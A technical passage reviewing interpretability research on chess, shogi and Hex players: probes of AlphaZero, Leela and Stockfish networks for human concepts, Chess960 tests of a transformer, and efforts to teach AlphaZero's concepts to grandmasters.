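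The best-known work is on shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. In 2011 Xiaohong Wan, Keiji Tanaka and colleagues in Japan compared professionals with amateurs and found two brain responses specific to professionals. The precuneus, at the back of the brain near the midline, responded when they looked at board positions. The caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain that is also involved in habits, responded when they had to find the best next move very quickly. Activity in the two regions rose and fell together.

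Professionals might differ from amateurs in many ways besides practice, so the group then trained novices on a simplified board game for 15 weeks. Activity in the caudate nucleus increased as the novices became better at finding good moves quickly, and it was stronger in those who performed better. The activity is therefore probably connected with learned, rapid move choice, but it doesn't show which move a player has in mind or how good the player thinks it is.

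In *It Takes Two*, Bilalić, Kiesel and colleagues (2011) found that experts were faster than novices in a chess recognition task, and that skilled recognition engaged areas at the side of the brain in both hemispheres. Someone who saw only these scans might be able to tell that a player was recognising chess pieces, but not whether the player preferred White or Black.

Wan, Kang Cheng and Tanaka came closer to measuring an evaluation in 2015. They asked experienced shogi players to decide quickly whether a position called for attack or defence, before thinking about a particular move. Activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back of the brain, varied with the value of attacking, while activity in the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, towards the front, varied with the value of defending. If that interpretation is right, the brain makes at least two separate valuations of a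 position and compares them, which is hard to reconcile with the single response the Dreyfuses described.

Even so, this is a correlation between signal strength and estimated value across many positions. It does not show that a brain scan could reveal which side a master thinks is better in a single position. Something that tends to accompany a good attack, such as excitement or an exposed king, could also produce part of the signal. Changing the signal could test whether players use it, but doing so precisely enough is hardly possible in a human brain.

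## Probing AlphaZero for human chess concepts

Researchers can record every activation in a neural network, which they cannot do for every cell in a grandmaster's brain. McGrath and colleagues recorded AlphaZero's activations in a study posted in 2021 and published in a journal in 2022. One of the colleagues was Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007. Most later attempts to find human concepts inside chess networks start from the study's methods.

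Researchers looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero because it had never seen a human game. Earlier studies had found human concepts in other neural networks, such as units in image classifiers that respond to recognisable objects. But those networks had learned from pictures labelled by people or text written by people, so the concepts could have come from the human data.

### Chess concepts as functions

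McGrath and colleagues write each concept as a function $c$ of the network's input $\mathbf{z}_0$. Their simplest example is the bishop pair:

$$c(\mathbf{z}_0) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the side to move has a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Other concepts can take many values, such as the difference in the number of pawns.

McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, an old version that they chose deliberately so that readers could relate the results to earlier observations. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, explain what the main terms measure in a later version of the engine:

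| Term | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Material | The value of the pieces, by type and location |
| Imbalance | Particular combinations of pieces, above all the bishop pair |
| Mobility | How many safe squares the pieces can move to |
| King safety | Weak squares and pawn shelter around the king, and the enemy's attacking chances |
| Threats | Attacks on the opponent's weak points |
| Space | How many squares in the centre are secure |

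McGrath and colleagues also used Stockfish's total score, which combines all its terms, as a concept, and they programmed 116 concepts of their own. Most of those they discuss are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the side to move is in check, can capture the opponent's queen, or has a pawn pinned to its king.

Defining concepts by formula makes them precise, but a little narrower than what players mean by them. Two masters may argue about king safety, but Stockfish 8 computes it with one particular formula, and a probe can only find that formula or something close to it.

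### The sparse linear probe

The researchers took positions from 100,000 games in ChessBase, a large archive of human chess, and removed duplicates. They trained each probe on 100,000 positions, tuned it on another 30,000, and tested it on a further 30,000. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left only about 50,000 training positions for some rare concepts.

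AlphaZero had never trained on these games, but humans played them, so they contain the kinds of positions for which people developed their concepts. The probes might do worse on the stranger positions that AlphaZero reaches when it plays itself.

Each layer has 16,384 activations, which is 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares. The probe for layer $d$ multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant:

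$$g(\mathbf{z}_d) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{16384} w_j\, z_{d,j}$$

For a yes-or-no concept, the sum then goes through the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns it into a number between 0 and 1. Training looks for the weights that make the following quantity as small as possible, while the settings of AlphaZero itself stay fixed:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(g(\mathbf{z}_d^{(i)}) - c(\mathbf{z}_0^{(i)})\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} |w_j|$$

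The first term is the average squared error over the $N$ training positions. The second term penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a probe with over 16,000 weights could fit many chance patterns in its training positions that don't hold for new ones.

Penalising the absolute size of the weights also makes most of them exactly zero, which is why the probe is called "sparse". Suppose that without the penalty the best weights for two unrelated activations would be 0.3 and 0.05, and that moving a weight away from its best value raises the error by the square of the distance. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty reduces the larger weight to 0.2 and the smaller one to zero, because any nonzero value for the smaller weight would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the error. The researchers chose $\lambda$ by trying several values and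 keeping the one that gave the best predictions on held-out positions.

A more powerful probe would often score higher, but its score would be weaker evidence of what AlphaZero computes. A large neural network could calculate from the piece locations whether a queen is under attack, even if AlphaZero never did. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of AlphaZero's activations, so it computes little itself, but it misses anything AlphaZero stores in a more complicated form.

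### Scores and controls

For concepts with many values, the score is $r^2$, the share of the variation in the concept that the probe accounts for:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (c_i - g_i)^2}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}$$

Here $c_i$ is the true value for position $i$, $g_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the average true value. Suppose Stockfish scores four positions at +2, 0, −1 and −1 pawns. The average is 0, so the denominator is 4 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the probe predicts +1, +0.5, −1 and −0.5, the squared errors are 1, 0.25, 0 and 0.25, which sum to 1.5. Then $r^2$ is 1 − 1.5/6 = 0.75. A probe that always predicted the average would score 0. At 0.75 the typical error is half as large as the typical spread of the scores, so the predictions broadly follow the scores but can be far off for a single position.

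For yes-or-no concepts, the score is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that guessing gives 0. A probe that is right 90% of the time gets 0.8.

One control was to train the same probe on the raw board, where some concepts are much easier to read than others. A linear probe can read the bishop pair almost directly, by giving every bishop the same weight and checking whether the sum is closer to two than to one. It can't detect an attacked queen this way, because whether a rook attacks the queen depends on both pieces' positions and on what is between them. High accuracy in a deep layer is therefore much more informative for the attacked queen than for the bishop pair.

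In another control, the researchers assigned random answers to the positions, and the probes scored zero at every layer, as they should. The journal version also points to a third comparison, with the network before any training. An untrained network already mixes its input in complicated ways, and a probe might benefit from that alone. For many concepts, though, probes of the untrained network also scored low, so what they found for those concepts after training had come from learning.

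### When and where the concepts appear

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training, which ran for a million steps of 4,096 positions each. They call their charts of the results "what-when-where plots".

In many of these charts, accuracy is low throughout the network until about 32,000 steps, 3% of the way through training, and then rises quickly. In the trained network, accuracy climbs over the early layers and levels off around layer 10. McGrath and colleagues could predict Stockfish's total score with an $r^2$ above 0.75 from layer 10 onwards. That is high for a network that had never been given Stockfish's evaluations, but total score is also the concept one would most expect to find, since any strong player has to know roughly who is winning.

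"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" concludes that the first half of the network does the computation relevant to human concepts, and that the later layers either select moves or compute something outside its list of concepts. The levelling-off in probe accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because each layer only adjusts the previous layer's output, so information tends to stay available even if no later layer needs it.

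A decline is more interesting, because the network must have changed or obscured the information. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score becomes harder to predict from the later layers. Imbalance can be recovered from early layers but not from the last one. Predictions of Stockfish's threats term first improve and then get worse as AlphaZero becomes stronger. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) also reports that human concepts become weaker in the deeper layers of a chess network.

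One possible reason is that the network no longer needs to represent the concept separately. Once it has computed that an extra rook won't save the game, the rook count is less useful. Another possibility is that AlphaZero has learned a better version of the concept that agrees less with Stockfish's formula, which would fit the threats result. The information may also still be there in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

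Pálsson and Björnsson showed that the last of these can happen, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*. They trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and rebuild the board from them, and it learned to do this almost perfectly. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at detecting whether White had a queen, even though the rebuilt board reliably showed this. A small neural network did better as a probe. AlphaZero's layers don't compress the position like this, so the problem may be milder there, but a falling probe score isn't enough to show that a network has lost a concept.

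Nobody outside DeepMind could rerun these experiments, because AlphaZero's weights are not public. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated part of the study on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's design and trains on games generated by volunteers' computers. They used 12 snapshots of a network with the same 20-layer structure and tested eight concepts plus a set of random labels. Their charts closely resembled those for AlphaZero. The network first learned to represent whether it was in check, and soon afterwards whether either queen was under threat. Concepts about pawns were stronger in the early layers. The findings therefore extend beyond DeepMind's network, at least for fairly simple concepts.

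### When a queen can be taken

McGrath and colleagues also examined the largest errors of their best probe for Stockfish's total score, which used layer 10 of the fully trained network. They selected the 0.05% of test positions where the probe was most wrong, about 15 of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

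Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's queen and White is about to recapture. Stockfish's evaluation function counts the pieces on the board, so it scores White as a queen behind. This doesn't hurt Stockfish's play, because it plays out pending captures before relying on the evaluation. AlphaZero's search has no such rule and may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the recapture. The probe was trained to predict Stockfish's evaluation, but its only input was AlphaZero's activations, which apparently already reflected the loss of Black's queen.

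In these positions the "error" is therefore a disagreement between two evaluations, and the one from AlphaZero's activations is more accurate. Someone who looked only at $r^2$ would have counted it against the network. This doesn't mean that poor predictions generally indicate superior knowledge. The researchers could recognise the pattern here because all 12 positions had the same obvious feature, and any player can check that the queen is about to be captured. Most of the remaining error may just come from the probe's inaccuracy.

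The positions also show that the network takes some account of what happens next, which McGrath and colleagues call a minimal form of look-ahead. They find another sign of it in the concept of a mate threat, meaning that the opponent could give checkmate in one move. Accuracy on this concept keeps rising throughout the network instead of levelling off halfway. Detecting a single capture or a mate in one is still much simpler than planning, and later work, including *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), examines how Leela's network handles longer lines.

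### From concepts to the value output

To connect the concepts with AlphaZero's verdict, McGrath and colleagues also worked in the other direction, and tried to predict the network's value output from a handful of human concepts. Their model is

$$\hat{v}(\mathbf{z}_0) = \tanh\left(b + \sum_k w_k\, c_k(\mathbf{z}_0)\right)$$

where the function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to +1, the scale of the value output. They fitted the weights on 100,000 positions, separately for each stage of training.

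In the simplest version, the concepts are the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Suppose, for illustration, that a pawn has a weight of 0.2 and a knight 0.6. If $b$ is zero, a player who is a knight ahead gets tanh(0.6), or 0.54, and one who is a knight and a pawn ahead gets tanh(0.8), or 0.66. Dividing every weight by the pawn's gives each piece's value in pawns, which is three for the knight here. AlphaZero's actual piece values settled close to the usual textbook ones after 128,000 training steps.

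In the other version, the concepts are the six Stockfish terms in the table above. The researchers divided each term by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. At the start of training, no weight differed reliably from zero. The weights for material and space did by 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility did only after 8,000 steps, and didn't become substantial until 32,000 or later, around when the probes began to find these concepts in the activations. Imbalance got a small weight at 32,000 steps but soon lost it, which fits with its absence from the last layer.

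Kramnik's impressions of the games agree with this order. Before seeing the other results, he reviewed games between versions of AlphaZero from four stages of training. The version at 32,000 steps won all 100 of its games against the one at 16,000, which Kramnik attributed to the earlier version's crude evaluation of the pieces. He thought the main difference between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was king safety, because the earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own, though he also found the later version somewhat stronger in every respect.

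The fitted model only describes which concepts go along with AlphaZero's evaluation, so its weights don't establish the reasons for that evaluation. The side with more material usually has more mobility and more threats too, and the fitting procedure has to divide the weight among them somehow. A concept could also get a large weight because it accompanies something that isn't on the list of concepts.

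A complete account of AlphaZero's value output would still leave part of its judgement unexplained. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening that begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, many experts consider Black's replies 3...Nf6 and 3...a6 equally good. In two of the four complete training runs that McGrath and colleagues examined, the policy gave 3...Nf6 a probability of about 90%, and in the other two it gave 3...a6 nearly as much. Knowing which human concepts these networks represent would hardly be enough to predict which reply each one rates more probable.

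Humans and AlphaZero also developed their openings differently. In the earliest recorded games, nearly everyone began with 1.e4, and players widened their choice over the centuries. AlphaZero was at first about equally likely to play any of the 20 possible first moves, then narrowed its choice, adopting the popular ones mostly between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. The researchers note that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the human records come from relatively strong players, while AlphaZero's include its games as a beginner.

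### Probing Stockfish's own network

Stockfish switched from its hand-written evaluation to a small neural network in version 12. For some years the engine contained both, which let researchers compare the network with the human-written terms it had replaced. Pálsson and Björnsson made this comparison with version 14.1, using 100,000 positions from data generated by Leela.

They trained linear probes on the network's input and on the activations after its first hidden layer. They penalized the squares of the probes' weights, which makes the weights small but not zero. They didn't probe deeper layers because the network then splits into eight branches, one for each range of piece counts. Every concept was easier to predict after the first layer than from the input, but the amount of improvement varied widely. "Winnable", a term that lowers the score in endgames known to be hard to win, became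 more than four times as predictable, while the result for space hardly changed.

They also tried to predict the network's evaluation from the hand-written terms, much as McGrath and colleagues had done with AlphaZero. To find out how much each term contributes, they added it to different combinations of the other terms and averaged the gain in $r^2$, a measure known as the Shapley value. They did the same for the hand-written evaluation, which is the sum of these terms. The largest contributions were:

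| Term | Network's evaluation | Hand-written evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |

Pálsson and Björnsson say that the terms together explain less than half of the variation in the network's evaluation. But Shapley values should add up to the total variation explained, and theirs add up to about 0.75 for the network and 1.0 for the hand-written evaluation. Unless "less than half" and 0.75 come from different fits, one of them is wrong. Either way, at least a quarter of the variation in the network's evaluation isn't a simple sum of the terms that chess programmers had refined over many years.

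King safety is the clearest example of how a low score can be misread. It contributes less than a quarter as much to the network's evaluation as to the hand-written one, and the probes for it did poorly, but Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network evaluates king safety in its own, better way. They examined positions where the two evaluations favoured opposite sides and found that the hand-written one often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king at once, while the network's was more realistic. Their conclusion rests on inspecting selected positions, but Stockfish also plays better with the network, which suggests that the network isn't missing anything so important.

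The network also recognised forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, which the hand-written evaluation could discover only by search. Pálsson and Björnsson point out that the network has no policy output, so a network can learn such tactics without learning to predict moves. The result also complicates McGrath and colleagues' explanation for the captured queens, because Stockfish's search already plays out captures, so it should be less useful for its network to predict them. Perhaps the network learned to do so from its training data, since a network trained to match evaluations from a stronger source can absorb the results of looking ahead even if its own engine doesn't require them.

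### What a good score leaves open

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the probes measure only correlation. Later researchers therefore tested more directly whether a network uses a concept, for example in the board game Hex.

For chess, Pálsson and Björnsson found a way to measure how much a concept matters without touching the activations. They retrained Stockfish's network six times, each time leaving out all positions that showed a certain concept, and had each new version play 9,000 games against the normal one. The loss in Elo points then serves as a measure of the concept's importance:

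| Positions left out of training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has the bishop pair | 21.7 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last concept was designed to be useless, and its loss is within the margin of error. Linear probes on the normal network found the queen concept most easily and the dark-squared pawns least easily. Between those extremes, they were a poor guide to importance. The probes scored almost the same for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although the loss for the bishop pair was about twice as large. The correlation between probe accuracy and importance was 0.69, but with only six concepts, one that large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

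The correlation rose to 0.92 when the probe was a neural network and the measure was how far accuracy fell after retraining without the concept. This method is better for anyone who can retrain the network. It is still imperfect, because leaving out positions also removes whatever else those positions had in common.

Hammersborg and Strümke tried to guarantee that an explanation shows only information the network uses. They put a filter in front of a new network, which learned to imitate an existing chess network's policy while the filter removed as many pieces as it could. The new network can't have used a piece it never received. But in one position with a mate in one, the filter gave little importance to the king about to be mated. When they moved this king to a less usual square, its importance went up. They suspect that the network could guess where a castled king stands from the pieces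 around it. So the explanation may leave out a piece that is essential to the reasoning.

Overlap between concepts is a further problem. Pálsson and Björnsson cite work outside chess in which researchers used probes to delete a concept from a network. Some of the concept survived, and the deletion sometimes destroyed other information the network needed, because the probe had also relied on that information.

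There is also no score above which one can say that a network represents a concept. The controls show only that training raises the score. An $r^2$ of 0.75 for Stockfish's total score is impressive, but the unexplained quarter of the variance could be noise, a better evaluation than Stockfish's, or both.

Finally, the results depend on how the programmers of one engine, Stockfish, defined their terms. The developers removed those definitions with the rest of the hand-written evaluation in version 16.1, in 2024. Version 18, from 2026, gives the network information about threatened pieces as input, so a probe for threats might now do well before the network has computed anything.

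*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* nevertheless reuses Stockfish 8's terms because they keep its measurements comparable and chess players can understand them. It treats the terms as readable functions of a position, not as an authority on who is better, so the engine's strength doesn't matter. This is reasonable when a probe succeeds, but the quality of the definition matters a great deal when a probe fails, as king safety shows. The forum post *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* welcomes the AlphaZero study but raises the related worry that the approach will be hard to extend to fuzzier subjects where nobody can write reliable definitions.

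### Factors without a definition

McGrath and colleagues also searched the activations for patterns that nobody had defined in advance. Each layer produces 256 non-negative numbers per square. Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for a small set of patterns, 36 per layer in this case, that can be added together in different amounts to approximate the numbers for every square. In symbols, $Z \approx \Omega F$, where each row of $Z$ holds the activations for one square, the 36 rows of $F$ are the patterns, and $\Omega$ holds the amount of each pattern in each square. Because no amount can be negative, patterns can't cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to interpret.

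One can then colour each square of a chessboard by how strongly it shows a pattern, and look for what the coloured squares have in common. The researchers recognised several patterns this way and put the complete set online, but they could not explain most of those in the later layers, where the probes for human concepts had stopped improving. The method does not require a predefined concept, but a person still has to recognise what a pattern represents. If it corresponds to nothing in human chess, that person would first have to learn the concept. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* later tried to teach such concepts to grandmasters.

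## Testing probed concepts in Hex and Chess960

The AlphaZero probes found human concepts in the network's activations but could not show that the network used them to choose moves. At about the same time, Lovering, Forde and colleagues at Brown University were looking for ways to judge such networks by more than their results, which can hide flaws. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) applied two methods from language-model research, probes and behavioural tests, to an AlphaZero-style player of the board game Hex.

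In Hex, two players take turns to fill cells on a board of hexagons. Each player owns two opposite edges, and the first to join them with an unbroken chain of pieces wins. Pieces never move or leave the board, and a game can't end in a draw. The network had learned from self-play on a 9×9 board in earlier work by the researcher Andy Jones. With a small tree search of 64 nodes, it won 92% of its games as Black against MoHex, a Hex program that plays perfectly on boards of this size. (Black moves first, and a perfect first player always wins.)

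### Bridges and dead cells

The simplest Hex concept is the bridge, which is two pieces of one colour that don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the owner can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

Lovering and colleagues took nine concepts from Hex strategy guides. One is the bridge, three are larger patterns that contain bridges, and one is a pattern that guarantees a connection to an edge. Two concern ladders, in which one player keeps threatening to connect along an edge and the other keeps blocking. The last two are kinds of cell where a player shouldn't move. A dead cell can't affect the result whichever colour fills it, and a captured cell is one that its owner can make dead if the opponent plays there.

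For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated boards with and without it, about 2,000 for training and 500 for testing, and trained linear probes on the network's layers. As a control, they scrambled the boards, using the same random rearrangement of cells each time. A scrambled bridge is still a fixed set of cells that a probe can learn to spot, but it means nothing in Hex. They scored each concept by subtracting the probe's accuracy on scrambled boards from its accuracy on real ones.

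The probes did much better on real boards. They detected short-term concepts best in the final layers and long-term concepts best in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues call a concept short-term if using it is enough to win the game, and long-term otherwise.

### Making the network use a bridge

To test whether the network uses bridges, the researchers put one at a random place on the board, connected its two ends to Black's edges, and scattered other pieces around it. White then played in one of the bridge's two empty cells, and Black could win only by filling the other. The researchers built 100 boards like this for each test.

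The researchers had to test positions where the network needed the bridge to win. Its training rewards winning, but not winning sooner, so when it doesn't use a bridge, it may just have another way to win. In one endgame from self-play, Black had three bridges and a certain win, and the network valued nearly every move above 0.98. When the researchers let it play on 100 times, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of them.

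The same problem spoils the test for dead and captured cells. The researchers let the network play on and checked whether it filled such a cell. At the end of training it still did so in about a quarter of the tests, and they conclude that it hasn't fully mastered these concepts. But they point out that a wasted move does no harm in a game that is already won. A fairer test would use positions in which one wasted move loses the game.

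### Search first, network later

Lovering and colleagues ran the tests on 20 snapshots from the network's training. The player began to pass the behavioural tests about halfway through training, and its search improved before its policy did. Probe accuracy began to rise even later, but both measures levelled off near the end. Probes could easily detect only the ladder concepts from early on, perhaps because ladders occur along the edges and take fewer forms.

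The researchers think this happens because the search discovers a concept first, by trying moves until it finds the winning reply. In their account, training then pushes the policy towards the moves the search selects, and the network gradually comes to represent what those moves have in common. The researchers also checked whether the network had to learn the layout of the board first. Its first layer did come to represent neighbouring cells as similar, but this began only after the first improvements in the behavioural tests.

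This order of events is plausible, but testing the complete player gives only weak evidence about concepts, because a search of 64 nodes can find the only winning reply without a concept of a bridge. The policy's own success is better evidence of what the network has learned. The late rise in probe accuracy could also be partly an artefact, since a linear probe may miss a concept that the network already represents in a more complicated form.

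Lovering and colleagues showed that their network contains information about bridges and plays as if it uses that information, which is more than the AlphaZero study had shown. But they did not change any activations, so the information the probe reads could still be different from the information that produces the move.

### Six themes and a shuffled back rank

A probe might also find a concept only on familiar kinds of boards. Semyon Lomasov and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces before the game. The pawns start in their usual places and the aim is the same, but memorised openings don't help.

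*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the network, a transformer with 270 million parameters. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. Given a chess position, written as 77 characters, and one possible move, the network estimates the chance of winning after that move. To play, it rates every legal move this way and picks the best, without any search. It learned from 15 billion Stockfish evaluations of moves in 10 million online games, and reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs.

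Lomasov and colleagues took their standard positions from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection for testing chess engines. They used six of its themes: knight outposts, center control, open files and diagonals, pawn play in the center, and pawn advances on each wing. For Chess960 they collected 240 positions from high-level games, 40 per theme, and had players rated above 2200 label them.

They trained three kinds of probe. The most successful, the concept vector, gives each position a score $v^\top r$, where $r$ holds the 1,024 activations at the place in the input where the move stands. Training looks for a $v$ that makes this quantity small:

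$$\lambda \lVert v \rVert_1 + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \max\left(0,\; v^\top r_i^- - v^\top r_i^+\right)$$

Each of the $B$ pairs consists of a position with the concept ($r^+$) and one without it ($r^-$). A pair adds to the sum only if the position without the concept scores higher. The first term keeps most weights at zero, as in the AlphaZero probes. (As printed, the formula is smallest when all the weights are zero, so the actual training must have stopped early or included some further condition.)

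The researchers compared four scenarios. In I, they trained and tested the probes on standard chess. In II, they trained on standard chess and tested on Chess960. In III, they used both kinds of position for both purposes, and in IV only Chess960. The concept vectors had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Theme | I | II | III | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 82.2 | 72.5 |
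| Pawn play in the center | 85.7 | 74.6 | 86.9 | 76.5 |
| Advancement of f/g/h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 83.9 | 68.7 |
| Advancement of a/b/c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 82.7 | 74.2 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 78.3 | 65.6 |
| Center control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 82.8 | 74.6 |

Lomasov and colleagues also probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 separately. Accuracy was highest in the early layers and typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than abstract understanding, and that its later layers drift towards "alien" representations.

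### Chess960 and random boards

The design resembles the recall experiments with random positions. Both remove familiar patterns to test how much of the player's knowledge depends on them. But Chess960 removes much less, because its games develop normally after an unusual start and can reach ordinary positions, whereas a random board destroys most of the relations between pieces.

The probes also kept most of their accuracy on Chess960. For knight outposts, they beat guessing by 33.6 points on standard chess and 22.4 points on Chess960, so two thirds of the advantage remained. If the probes had picked up only memorised opening patterns, they should have done much worse. A master's memory drops far more on random boards, and psychologists don't usually take that as evidence that masters don't understand chess.

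A more basic difference is that the recall task tests the player, while this experiment tests a probe. One can test whether the network itself depends on familiar positions by having it play Chess960. Lomasov and colleagues write that its performance collapses in Chess960, but the test Ruoss and colleagues report used their smallest network, with nine million parameters. That network's rating against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539.

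In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's best move. It was weaker than the network that Lomasov and colleagues probed. In Chess960 games, 99.4% of its moves were legal, although nothing forced it to follow the rules. Its Lichess rating was 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in standard chess. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, however, it dropped from third place in standard chess to fifth of six in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that human opponents also lose their memorised openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches just as well from any starting position.

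So networks of this kind play Chess960 worse than standard chess, by an amount that depends on the network and the opponent. They have not memorised whole positions, since nearly every game soon reaches a position they have never seen. Ruoss and colleagues rule out memorisation for this reason. Lomasov and colleagues don't contradict this, because they mean smaller patterns, which human masters also rely on.

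### Small samples and ambiguous labels

Lomasov and colleagues describe the fall in probe accuracy from scenario I to scenario II as 10–20%. In their table, accuracy falls by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across the 18 combinations of six themes and three kinds of probe, and only four of the falls reach ten points. Relative to accuracy in scenario I, only ten of the 18 reach 10%.

They give no margins of error, but one can estimate them. According to jomega, in *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*, each standard theme has 100 positions. If the tests used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, there were 200 for standard chess and 80 for Chess960. The standard error of the Chess960 score for knight outposts is then $\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.28 / 80}$, or five points, and that of the difference between the two scores is nearly six. The measured fall was 11 points, but the true fall could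 easily be 6 or 17. All 18 scores fell, though, so the decline is probably real.

The decline may come from the probe rather than the network. The network could represent an outpost in Chess960 with a somewhat different combination of activations, which a probe trained on standard chess would miss. In that case, a probe trained on Chess960 should do better, but for knight outposts it didn't (72.5% against 72.4%). However, with five-fold cross-validation, that probe was trained on only 32 examples of the concept, compared with 100 for the standard chess probe.

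Scenario III is weak evidence in the other direction. If training on both kinds of position made no difference, the score for knight outposts should be the weighted average of 83.6% and 72.4%, or 80.4%. It was 82.2%, and the other five themes also scored above their averages. Some of this gain may come from having more examples.

I think the labels are a bigger problem than the sample size.

The Strategic Test Suite sorts positions by the type of move that is best. *Knight OutPosts/Centralization/Repositioning* (Strategic Test Suite, 2009) describes its 100 positions as calling for a knight move to the centre, back to a better route, or onto a weak square as an outpost. *STS (v12.0)* (Swaminathan, 2010) similarly describes "center control" as posting a piece in the centre, with no pawn moves.

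The concept vector uses the activations at the move's location, so it could score well on "knight outposts" by detecting a knight move, without any information about outposts. The scores are consistent with this. The four themes that involve a single type of piece, knights or pawns, all score above 83% in scenario I, while the two that involve several types score below 79%. If the experts who labelled the Chess960 positions looked for actual outposts, the label's meaning also changed between training and test, and accuracy would fall even if the network treated both kinds of chess alike.

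### What the last layers keep

The move could also explain why accuracy falls in the later layers. The network outputs only an estimate of how good the move is, so the last layers have little use for information about which piece is moving. A probe that relied on this information would become less accurate in later layers, regardless of whether the network's concepts changed.

The information may also be elsewhere in the same layer. One of the three probes, a small neural network, reads the activations for the entire input, and Lomasov and colleagues take its low scores as further evidence of alien representations. But this probe receives all the information the simpler ones use, so it could in principle make the same predictions. In scenario I it scored 62% for knight outposts, while logistic regression scored 80% from the move's activations alone. That gap must come from how well the probe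 learned from so few examples, so its failure in layer 15 is weak evidence of what the layer contains.

Human concepts also faded in AlphaZero's late layers, and in the Hex network the long-term concepts were clearest in the middle layers. Most of the six chess themes are long-term in this sense, because an outpost or an open file rarely wins a game by itself. As with AlphaZero, the network may no longer need these concepts once it has evaluated the move.

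## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues could only probe AlphaZero for concepts that someone had already defined. Several of the same researchers then looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues first reported this work in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, followed in March 2025.

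"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that must be useful, contain nothing superfluous, and help another player who acquires it. The paper represents a concept inside AlphaZero as a direction, a list of weights for a layer's activations that gives every position a score. A linear probe scores positions the same way, but here nobody has specified beforehand what the scores should be.

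### A direction from two lines of play

The researchers wanted concepts that explain plans, so they compared sequences of moves instead of single positions. They began with AlphaZero's games and two versions of the network, one rated 75 Elo points above the other. They kept only positions where the two policies favoured different moves, because the choice of move in those positions depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training.

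From each position they ran AlphaZero's tree search and took the line it preferred, along with an inferior line that had a lower value or fewer visits. If the two lines had similar values and visit counts, they discarded the pair, since AlphaZero's choice might have been arbitrary. They then solved this problem:

$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t \le T$$

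Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ hold the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and inferior lines, and $T$ is the length of the line. The method minimises $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute weights, while requiring the weights to score the preferred line at least as high as the inferior one at every step. As in the AlphaZero probes, penalising absolute size makes most of the weights exactly zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, the method reverses the inequality.

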